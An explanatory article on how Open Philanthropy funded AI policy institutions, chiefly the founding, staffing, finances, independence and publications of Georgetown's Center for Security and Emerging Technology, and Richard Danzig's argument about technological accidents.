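# Effective altruist funding of AI policy institutions and the founding of CSET

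## Why a philanthropy began to pay for AI policy work

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, was for about a decade the largest funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with the resources available. From 2019 it paid for think tanks, fellowships and research programmes that advised governments on artificial intelligence (AI). Its first large grant for this work was $55 million to Georgetown University for a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). People funded by Open Philanthropy or connected to the movement later worked on or near American export controls on chips, a presidential order on AI, the British government's AI institute and the European Union's AI Act. Observers still disagree about how much of this the grants caused and whether it made a catastrophe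 less likely.

Effective altruism (EA) took its name in Oxford in late 2011, when two groups needed a common legal home: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism the following year. The movement starts from the observation that the same sum does far more good for some causes than for others, so donors should compare causes before choosing one. Many adherents therefore support cheap health measures in poor countries or work to help farm animals. Others give priority to catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. They reason that if enough present and future lives are at stake, slightly reducing the probability of disaster can outweigh a certain benefit today. Concern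 about AI belongs to this second strand. EA's name became a liability in Washington after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known donors.

### The donors and their method

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Critics of Moskovitz's policy giving object that he also invested early in the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It made all its early AI policy grants under that name, then renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it had begun to advise many donors instead of working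 mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna. By then, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

The funder chooses causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and tractability is how much difference more money would make. Because the funder favours neglected problems, it tends to enter subjects with few established experts to tell it when it is wrong.

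Within a cause, a staff member called the grant investigator learns the field, looks for people to fund and writes an internal case. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for years, used the word "recommended" in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* for a grant that an investigator had proposed and that he and Tuna had approved. After the decision, other staff rewrote the internal case for the public, and their version became the published reasons for the grant. The funder separated the two steps so that investigators would not avoid grants that are hard to explain. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a similar process today, in which senior leaders must approve a recommendation but often defer to the specialist, and investigators forecast the odds of success and track how their forecasts turn out. One grant went from proposal to approval in three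 days.

Open Philanthropy set out its attitude to failure, which it calls "hits-based giving", in an essay of April 2016. It is open to work that is more than 90% likely to fail, provided that the rare success would be large enough to make up for the failures. For example, it would see equal promise in a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and another of the same size that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have the same expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, of 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000 = 500). The funder's favourite precedent is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. A closer precedent for policy is the American conservative legal movement, whose donors spent heavily on distant goals without being able to predict success.

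These successes were chosen in hindsight, and the essay acknowledges the risk of survivorship bias in a footnote. The bigger difficulty is that outsiders can hardly ever fault the method on a single case, since most grants are expected to fail. They would have to judge the whole portfolio over many years, and in policy work even the successes are hard to identify. The essay also acknowledges that many staff belonged to the EA community and that some were friends with likely advisers and grantees. Instead of adopting a rule that would exclude such people, the funder chose to disclose these ties and deliberately seek opposing views. It accepted that outsiders would often think it was in a bubble, and that they might sometimes be right.

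### From technical research to policy

When Open Philanthropy first looked into AI, in 2015, it found very little to fund. Its write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists a handful of small institutes. The two with known budgets, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, each had about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to a third group, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers. More than 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total, which suggested that people were willing to do the work.

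In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the cause would become a major priority. His argument rests on "transformative AI", which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more, an estimate he considered moderately robust, and had high confidence that the chance was at least 1%. He saw two main routes to catastrophe. Someone might misuse the technology, or a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers could neither foresee nor stop. He guessed that the second was fairly unlikely, but thought the stakes were high enough to make it important anyway. His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable,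 because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile.

He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive, and he worried that people he paid to talk about misuse would have an incentive to attract attention and so bring such regulation closer. He still wanted institutions with real policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should react in different scenarios, even if their advice for the foreseeable future was to leave the field alone. Critics later accused the programme of pushing Washington into AI regulation, though part of its original purpose was to prevent bad regulation.

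The organisation did not immediately put much money into policy work. In 2017 it recommended about $40 million in grants on AI risk. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that $30 million of this went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and another $6.5 million to three grants for technical safety research. Roughly $3.5 million was left for everything else, including policy.

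One reason the funder turned towards governments was concern about how powerful actors would respond to the prospect of transformative AI. In a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, its programme officer for AI, Dewey, called these dangers "strategic risks" and discussed them before technical ones because he thought the EA community had neglected them. Even if a laboratory solved its technical problems, a race between states could leave it no time to apply the solutions.

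The other reason was timing. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public page for the 2019 grant, predicted that calls for government action would become more frequent if research kept up its pace, and that the effects of such action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. An institution takes years to build, so if decisions were coming and their content was still unknown, it made sense to fund a group of people who would be able to judge them when they arrived.

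Luke Muehlhauser, the investigator for that grant, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* in late 2020 that for many policy goals the funder did not know whether success would be good or bad for society. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead to states with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty". In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 40 units. If the 40% is really a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 10. Muehlhauser's answer was to pay for research into which goals are worth having, for training, and for better-informed advice. This leaves a gap in the argument, because advisers end up recommending particular policies, and a funder that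 cannot tell which policies help will also struggle to tell whether its advisers do. Building expertise postpones the problem, perhaps usefully, until more is known.

### AI policy in Washington before 2019

Some federal work on AI policy was already under way in late 2016. In October the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI along with a plan for federal research, and in November a Senate subcommittee under Ted Cruz held a hearing on the subject. After the administration changed, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had no confirmed director from January 2017 until January 2019. Congress had closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

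In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, and in June 2018 it created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread such tools through the armed services. That September its research agency, DARPA, announced that it would spend up to $2 billion on AI research. China's government had published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the plan probably did more to interest Congress in AI than any argument about catastrophic risk. In August 2018 Congress used the annual defence bill to create a National Security Commission on AI.

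Few organisations outside government worked on AI policy. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, convened a task force on AI in 2018. The AI Now Institute in New York worked on bias, labour and civil liberties. A few university researchers wrote about AI and war. The few million dollars that Open Philanthropy had left for policy in 2017 were tiny compared with DARPA's $2 billion for building the technology, but they mattered in so small a field. The shortage of people lasted. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, found that the funder's supporters and critics agreed its network had grown because Washington had so few staff with technical knowledge.

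Training compute is a good example of what such staff would need to understand. The term means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numerical settings inside it, as it processes text in small pieces called tokens. Each parameter costs about six operations per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

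6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A modern AI chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 25 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand such chips would need about nine days. Training compute appeals to policymakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because reaching a high total takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are physical goods that a government can count or withhold. Laws that use compute as a threshold write it as a power of ten. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about thirty times GPT-3's total, and 10²⁶ is about three hundred times. Compute is a crude measure of danger because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations.

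### What a think tank does, and what the law calls lobbying

Muehlhauser's model of success comes from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the collapsing Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote its report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke of its "astounding effect". Carter helped draft the bill that followed, and the Nunn-Lugar programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Carter joined the Pentagon in 1993 and became Secretary of Defense in 2015.

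The story includes every usual think tank channel except public testimony before a committee: a report with a workable proposal, a private briefing at the right moment, help with the text of a law, and an author who took the idea into government. CSET's founding goals, as Open Philanthropy listed them, are similar: they include briefings that offer "practical policy options" and preparing staff and students for policy jobs. But nobody can say how different the law would have been without the report, because the two senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them, according to his own account, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote.

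American law separates this work from lobbying, though not sharply. Most think tanks are charities or parts of universities, and a charity may lobby only as an insubstantial part of what it does. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, typically by telling a legislator or a legislator's aide to support or oppose a particular bill. Nonpartisan analysis does not count, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, so long as it lays out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not urge them to contact Congress. Testimony that a committee has requested in writing does not count either. Advice to an agency about a regulation or to the White House about an executive order is not lobbying either, because neither is legislation. A separate disclosure law does cover contacts with senior executive officials, but only for people who spend at least a fifth of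 their time for a client on lobbying. Private foundations are taxed on money they earmark for lobbying, but they may give general support to a charity that does some. A philanthropy that wants to affect AI policy therefore has good legal reasons to pay for research and people, and a well-timed memo to the right official can influence policy as much as a lobbyist's visit.

Recipients need not share the donor's beliefs. "EA-funded" means only that a person or organisation has received money from an EA-aligned donor, and "EA-linked" means that they have personal or professional ties to the movement. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would back work it thought useful "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI", and a spokesman told Politico in 2023 that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Both statements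 come from the funder, which had reason to play down its influence, but they are plausible because a field this small could not have supplied enough believers with security clearances and government careers. Funding can also influence researchers who don't share the donor's beliefs. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is overblown may still take up a topic because it has a grant attached. Critics made largely this complaint in 2023, saying that the funding determined which AI problems Congress heard about.

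## The 2019 grant that created CSET

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to create CSET. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced the grant in a single paragraph on 28 February and referred readers to the public grant page for the reasons. The average of $11 million a year was more than three times what Open Philanthropy had left for policy and other AI work in 2017. Georgetown called the new centre the largest in the United States working on AI and policy.

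Muehlhauser, the grant's investigator, reviewed the page but did not write it. CSET's staff also reviewed it before Open Philanthropy published it, so they had seen its list of risks and presumably accepted it.

### The stated case

Open Philanthropy saw the shortage of good advice for governments as one of the most important gaps in its AI work. It thought CSET was "the best chance we can expect to see for some time" to fill that gap, and an excellent bet by the standards of hits-based giving. The grant was large for Open Philanthropy, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. That is reasonable, since people with senior government careers rarely leave for an employer that may close within a year. Even with this grant, Open Philanthropy was giving less each year to AI risk than to global health or scientific research.

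CSET would start with AI and security. It would brief officials, prepare people for policy jobs, and track technology around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers. Open Philanthropy published no targets for these goals. The heading above them mentions plans for follow-up, but none are listed below it. Muehlhauser may have written private forecasts, but outsiders have only the goals, which a think tank could meet without improving policy.

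### Jason Matheny and the founding team

Much of the case for the grant rested on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. He had worked for many years in global health and contributed to *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a World Bank publication that compares the cost-effectiveness of health measures. He also co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research into meat grown from animal cells. Open Philanthropy took this record as a sign that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, a central aim of effective altruism.

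Matheny then moved into intelligence. He rose to direct the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and served as an Assistant Director of National Intelligence. He co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for federal AI research, and by the time of the grant he was a member of the new National Security Commission on AI.

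Few people had backgrounds in both national security and effective altruism. A director who knew only the security world might have lost interest in the funder's concerns about catastrophe, while one from the EA movement would have had trouble getting appointments at the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy asked about Matheny in several conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, and concluded that they respected him. It did not name them because they had spoken on the understanding that they would remain anonymous.

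Georgetown University said it was chosen over several other leading universities to host the centre. Matheny liked Georgetown's students, faculty and many graduates in government. He argued that demand for analysis of AI policy had grown much faster than supply, and that CSET should meet that demand before turning to other technologies.

Most of the senior people he recruited also came from government. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been a programme manager at IARPA and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science at the CIA's open-source unit. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker was a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown, had written a book on cybersecurity and international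 relations. Tessa Baker, the director of operations, had been a consultant to several federal agencies.

Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked for CSET's funder. She encountered effective altruism as a student in Melbourne, worked at GiveWell and became a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. In May 2017 she recommended $1.5 million for AI governance work at the UCLA law school. That August she recommended $260,000 to help Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, publish work on technological risk through the Center for a New American Security. She spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing studying Chinese and the country's AI industry as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre, then joined CSET in January 2019.

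The money for Danzig shows how closely connected the people in this field were. In its case for CSET, Open Philanthropy cited his report *Technology Roulette* for the view that technological superiority does not guarantee security, and disclosed in a footnote that it had paid for outreach about the report. Toner, who had recommended money for Danzig as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the think tank that his argument had helped to justify. The funder broke no rule, and Muehlhauser rather than Toner investigated the CSET grant, but these connections show why outsiders might think the funder was insular.

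While at CSET, Toner testified to a congressional commission on China in June 2019, earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown and wrote about AI safety for policymakers. In late 2021 Karnofsky invited her to take over his seat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She left the board days later under the deal that brought him back.

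### What Open Philanthropy thought could go wrong

The grant page lists four reservations. The most basic was that useful advice might not yet be possible, because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. Toner later described the same difficulty in an interview with CSET, saying that analysts in the early years had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones. By 2025, concrete work on advanced systems was often possible. Some of CSET's first reports addressed concrete questions that officials were already asking, about immigration and China's access to foreign AI technology. This was a sensible way to be useful in 2019, but it mostly postponed work on the funder's larger worries.

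Some of CSET's early work looks well timed in hindsight. It published a study of AI-written disinformation in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later claimed that this gave policymakers a head start (CSET, 2023). The dates are right, but the early publication helped only if officials used the study.

Karnofsky's worry about premature regulation applied to CSET too, since the center would draw attention to AI as a security problem. Open Philanthropy answered that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It published no other safeguard, so it was relying on trust in the people involved. Congress passed no general law regulating AI during the five years of the grant, but the government restricted chip exports in 2022 and issued a broad executive order on AI in 2023. Anyone who thinks those steps came too early has some reason to say the worry was justified,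 to the extent that CSET contributed to them.

Anna Puglisi, a former CSET researcher, told Congress in September 2024 that the Chinese genetics company BGI had threatened to sue her for libel over a report she wrote there, and that Georgetown had at first refused to indemnify her. After her testimony, the university said that it fully supported the report and would defend its authors in court if necessary. CSET's intellectual independence therefore depended on Georgetown's willingness to pay for lawyers as well as on its donor's restraint.

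Open Philanthropy's remaining reservation was about Matheny. It wrote that if he left, it would have to "reconsider our support for, and alignment with, the future plans for CSET". He left just over two years later.

### Matheny's departure and the second large grant

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million for general support and still described Matheny as its leader. He left for the Biden White House in March, and Murdick took over. In August Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38.92 million over three years, again for general support. Its short notice of that grant does not mention the change of director or the earlier reservation.

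The funder had promised only to reconsider, and it may well have done so in the five months between the two events. It had good reasons to keep funding CSET. Murdick had been at the center from the start, and by that August it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Matheny's move could also count as a success, since one of CSET's goals was to prepare people for important government jobs.

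Open Philanthropy committed almost $39 million when the first grant had more than two years left to run, although it could have waited to see how Murdick performed. The timing suggests that CSET depended on Matheny less than the funder had thought. Open Philanthropy had praised Matheny for sharing its interest in doing the most good, but in 2019 it had only listed Murdick's jobs. Either it had privately satisfied itself about Murdick's priorities or it had come to trust CSET without its founder, and the public record does not show which. Matheny did not return to CSET, and in 2022 he became head of the RAND Corporation, a much larger think tank.

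Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been a risk and that the new one was "a huge tangible validation" of CSET's effect on policy. The new grant showed that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but it is weaker evidence of CSET's effect on policy, because Open Philanthropy was judging one of its own largest grants.

### How much money CSET received

Published totals differ because writers have combined the grants differently. Open Philanthropy lists three grants for CSET's work on AI and a smaller one for biosecurity.

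| Date | Purpose | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Launch of CSET, over five years | $55.00m | $55.00m |
| January 2021 | General support | $8.00m | $63.00m |
| August 2021 | General support, over three years | $38.92m | $101.92m |
| Undated, after the August grant | Study of risky biological research, over three years | $3.33m | $105.25m |

CSET announced in August 2021 that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, but no single grant was for that amount. The most likely explanation is that CSET combined a $38.92 million grant with a $3.33 million grant for a study of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses, which makes $42.25 million. The Hoya repeated the $42 million figure and mentioned the original $55 million. Those two figures add up to $97 million, the total in some press reports, which leaves out an $8 million grant from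 January 2021. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, puts the increase at more than $50 million, which fits the $50.25 million total of all three later grants.

The best figure is therefore about $101.9 million for the AI grants and about $105 million in total. CSET expected its funding to last through 2025. Over the seven years from 2019 through 2025, $105 million averages about $15 million a year.

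Open Philanthropy gave CSET far more than any other donor did, including about $19 for every dollar from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The Hewlett Foundation, which has its own programme on cybersecurity, funded CSET's CyberAI Project, a team that studies how AI affects hacking and disinformation. It gave $3 million over three years in March 2022, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University* (2022), and CSET put the foundation's total support for the project at $5 million over five years. The foundation's *Georgetown University* (2023) lists a further general grant of $300,000, and its *Georgetown University* (2024) lists another of $275,000. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the CyberAI team $250,000 and then $500,000 the next year, according to CSET.

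### What CSET built

CSET began with two people, and in 2023 it had 63 full-time staff and 37 student interns. Unlike most think tanks, it hired data scientists, software engineers and translators to work alongside its policy analysts, so its researchers could work directly with Chinese documents and large datasets that few people in Washington had the time or skills to use.

For a study of China's army, for example, researchers went through thousands of public procurement documents, picked out nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards and identified the suppliers. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the army was buying from newer companies as well as its traditional state-owned contractors. Because the contracts record actual purchases, they are stronger evidence about links between civilian industry and the army than a general statement of Chinese policy would be. But this method only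 works while the records stay open. In May 2023 Chinese officials reportedly restricted foreign access to some public information because of studies by CSET and similar groups.

The translation team translated documents at the request of CSET's analysts and people outside the center. By 2023 it had translated 510 documents, mostly from Chinese, including China's five-year plan and its industrial strategy, "Made in China 2025". Of these, 192 were available to the public. CSET also runs a public data site, the Emerging Technology Observatory. One of its tools groups scientific papers to show what researchers around the world are working on, and another maps the supply chain for computer chips. For a study of the cybersecurity workforce, researchers used more than 513 million LinkedIn profiles, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

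Staff took these findings to officials in person. CSET claimed more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but about half of these were interviews with journalists or quotations in the press. The rest were eight testimonies and more than 300 briefings, or about six briefings a week. This shows that people in government were willing to listen, but not what they did afterwards.

CSET also made its own grants through Foundational Research Grants, a multimillion-dollar programme that Toner ran from 2022. It pays outside scientists for technical work on AI, including research on how to protect AI systems from attack and how to make increasingly general systems behave as intended. In 2024 one recipient, the nonprofit OpenMined, arranged for the AI company Anthropic and the British government to test a way to examine a private model without exposing the company's secrets. This programme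 was probably the CSET activity closest to the funder's concern that advanced AI might cause accidents.

CSET's goal of preparing people for government is the easiest for outsiders to check. By August 2021, former staff were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress, and current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. More than 70 Georgetown students had helped with research. Training people well also means that a think tank keeps losing them.

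### How independent CSET was

CSET's *Funding Policy* describes a research agenda that comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from gaps that staff notice. Employees must tell their managers about outside ties that overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in a register and can respond by adding a note to a report or taking someone off a project. Because the register is internal, outsiders learn only of the conflicts that CSET decides to publish. Disclosure matters in cases like that of Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when she co-wrote a CSET paper that discussed the company's safety record. Altman reportedly complained that the paper criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic.

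Large, long-term grants for general support gave CSET freedom to choose its research. Murdick said in 2021 that researchers could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables, which is unusual for a think tank. Open Philanthropy had its influence earlier, when it backed a director it trusted and agreed on the mission with him, so it had little need to edit reports. Tessa Baker told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement.

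There is some evidence that CSET's researchers thought for themselves. In his 2023 letter to supporters, Murdick warned that discussion of compute and AI governance could "drift toward groupthink" and said that CSET tried to add evidence. EA-linked researchers favoured measuring and controlling compute, so his warning was a mild criticism of people close to his main donor. The following February, two of his colleagues presented a paper, written with two co-authors, on whether compute was really what held AI research back. Toner also told CSET that it has no house view and that its researchers can disagree on controversial issues.

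CSET's claim that it does not advocate policies is harder to accept as it stands. The policy allows researchers to assess which actions would promote security, sometimes forcefully. In 2025 three of them wrote in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot" if it stopped states from regulating AI. CSET has also told donors that its work laid part of the groundwork for a 2022 law subsidising chip factories. It may never have lobbied for that law, but it can hardly claim to influence policy while saying that it only supplies data.

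### Money and leadership after the grants

Murdick told supporters in 2023 that CSET would look for a wider range of funding. Toner succeeded him on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). By August 2026, her CSET staff biography, *Helen Toner*, no longer described her as interim.

CSET's 2025 donor list does not include Open Philanthropy under either that name or its new one, Coefficient Giving. The list covers gifts made that year, so CSET may still have been spending earlier grants. Only Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Craig Falls, an individual, gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave at least $100,000, as did Hewlett and two others. Danzig also gave a small sum. The donors' minimum amounts total only about $2.4 million, but the $1 million band has no upper limit, so it is unclear from the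 list whether new gifts have replaced the $15 million a year.

CSET has also started the CSET Forum, a network of paying supporters that companies and foundations can join to work more closely with its experts.

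## How CSET joined national security to catastrophic risk

Security officials usually want their country to have a powerful technology before its rivals do. Open Philanthropy, which was worried about catastrophe, wanted to reach them because it thought they often wrongly assumed that being ahead made their country safe. In its public case for CSET, it took this argument from Richard Danzig, the former Secretary of the Navy whose work it had already funded.

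### Danzig's "Technology Roulette"

Danzig set out the argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek superiority over every potential adversary. But superiority protects a country mainly by deterring attackers, and deterrence cannot prevent an accident, because nobody has decided to cause one.

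Danzig also argued that success makes accidents more likely. Rivals soon acquire a new technology, and some will spend less on safety. As more countries use complex and opaque systems, those systems interact in ways nobody has tested. He expected the American security establishment to "lose control of what it creates" a number of times, and he saw no reliable way to estimate the risk. He thought the usual safeguard, keeping a human in the loop to approve what a machine does, had a small and shrinking benefit.

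Danzig distinguished accidents from "emergent effects", which appear in a whole system but not in any single part. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how states had adapted to new technology. An arms race is another example, since all the states may end up less safe even if each responds sensibly to its rivals.

He wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems that recover well from failure. His most demanding proposal was for the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents too, through shared reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties. A pathogen or AI system accidentally released by another country could harm Americans as much as one released by the United States.

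The part about accidents has some historical support. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that accidents with computerised early-warning systems caused numerous near-miss nuclear crises during the Cold War. It treats an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. It also warns that naval forces rely on navigation software like that of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017. However, it attributes such accidents partly to flaws in how militaries buy and develop software. Those flaws can exist without a race, so giving up the pursuit of superiority would not necessarily remove them.

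Danzig had drafted his manuscript before Open Philanthropy funded it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, the grant Toner had recommended would also let Danzig hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The funder already agreed with many of his concerns and considered him "a particularly good person to spread this type of message". In September 2018 it gave another $400,352 so that he could take his ideas to more American officials and to security leaders abroad. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* credits the first grant with allowing him to produce the report. On its later page about CSET, Open Philanthropy disclosed only that it had paid for outreach. *Technology Roulette* is therefore good evidence of what Open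 Philanthropy believed, but weaker evidence that an independent expert had reached the same view.

### The funder's reasoning

On the grant page, Open Philanthropy reasoned that governments would probably intervene more as AI improved, and that security and foreign policy officials would be among the main decision-makers. It thought these officials often focused too much on superiority. Some of the gravest risks from advanced AI were accidents, or emergent effects such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. Single-mindedly pursuing superiority could worsen all these risks. Officials who understood them could reduce them, and officials were more likely to listen to someone they already respected, such as Matheny.

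Officials could take catastrophic risk from AI seriously without believing in superintelligent machines. In late 2020 Muehlhauser described a scenario, which he hoped was very unlikely, where the United States and Russia use quite limited AI to automate key parts of their nuclear command systems, and the automation causes a large war that neither side intended.

Toner expected CSET to influence policy through small changes in what officials considered, and she doubted that anyone could carry out a grand plan for AI policy. She explained this in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which also received money from Open Philanthropy. She gave the example of Robert Kennedy, who influenced decisions in the Cuban missile crisis because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room did.

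The step from gaining officials' trust to changing their minds is the weakest in the argument. Advisers keep that trust partly by answering the questions officials ask, and in 2019 many of those questions were about China. Toner told Wiblin that CSET had so far focused on competition between the United States and China. She said she read about AI that could reason generally "on the weekends", because CSET worked on decisions that were coming up soon. Muehlhauser later listed CSET under training and advice on issues such as great-power competition. He listed other grants for work on high assurance, or strong evidence that an AI system will behave as intended.

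### What CSET published

CSET's interest in competition did not always lead it to favour restrictions. In testimony in June 2019, Toner warned the congressional commission on China not to treat AI like a rocket whose design could be kept inside the country. Researchers publish most advances openly, so controls on AI research would be hard to enforce, and they might drive scientists abroad. She told Wiblin that it sometimes helped to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a proposal and see whether it still made sense.

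She also favoured easier immigration for AI researchers. A chart in her testimony showed that migration had brought the United States a net gain of about 190,000 inventors and China a net loss of about 50,000. She thought the United States would keep its lead if it remained a place where talented people wanted to live.

Other papers dealt more directly with containing China. In 2021 CSET mapped AI talent and investment in Europe, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom to inform American leaders as they built alliances and tried "to curb China's growing influence". CSET also studied computer chips, which are easier to control than published research.

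In 2021, CSET began publishing *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introductory series of briefs by Toner and the machine-learning researcher Tim Rudner. They explained that engineers can show that an aircraft has an extremely low chance of failure but can't offer a similar guarantee for machine learning. They divided the problem into robustness, specification and assurance. A robust system keeps working safely in unfamiliar conditions. A well-specified one pursues the goal its designers intended, and assurance means people can understand and monitor what a system does.

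*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) presented these ideas to policymakers through stories. In one, an American missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. The first mistake is a failure of robustness. The war that follows is an emergent effect in Danzig's sense, because it depends on how the two countries' systems and commanders react to each other.

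Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure among the factors that make accidents more likely. They recommended that governments and companies share information about accidents and near misses, and that the government invest in safety research, standards and testing. They also wanted international cooperation through research alliances and intergovernmental organisations. Their summary does not mention opponents, though Danzig had thought it essential to involve them. The brief reached some military readers. Toner discussed it in an interview with *National Defense* magazine, which CSET announced in *Algorithmic Warfare*.

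CSET also published the data study *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* and a brief on how countries might verify an AI arms-control agreement, which it listed beside the safety series. With *AI Accidents* and the five briefs on safety concepts, that makes at least eight papers. Other CSET researchers also worked on related subjects, such as soldiers' trust in AI. By August 2021, before some of the eight came out, CSET had already published more than 120 reports. Safety was probably a much smaller part of its early work than China, talent and investment.

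Open Philanthropy did fund contact with rivals elsewhere. Its *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* announced $101,187 over 18 months for a group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to study confidence-building measures, steps that help states avoid miscalculation and conflict. Toner also spoke on the subject at a March 2021 event, which CNAS published as *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). The CNAS grant was about 0.2% as large as CSET's launch grant. That comparison exaggerates the difference in priority, because a working group needs far less money than a think tank, but Danzig's most demanding proposal still received little of the money that his argument helped to justify.

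### Whether the security framing feeds the race

An official who hears that AI could change the balance of power may start to worry about accidents, or may instead conclude that the United States must get the technology first, the attitude Danzig wanted to change.

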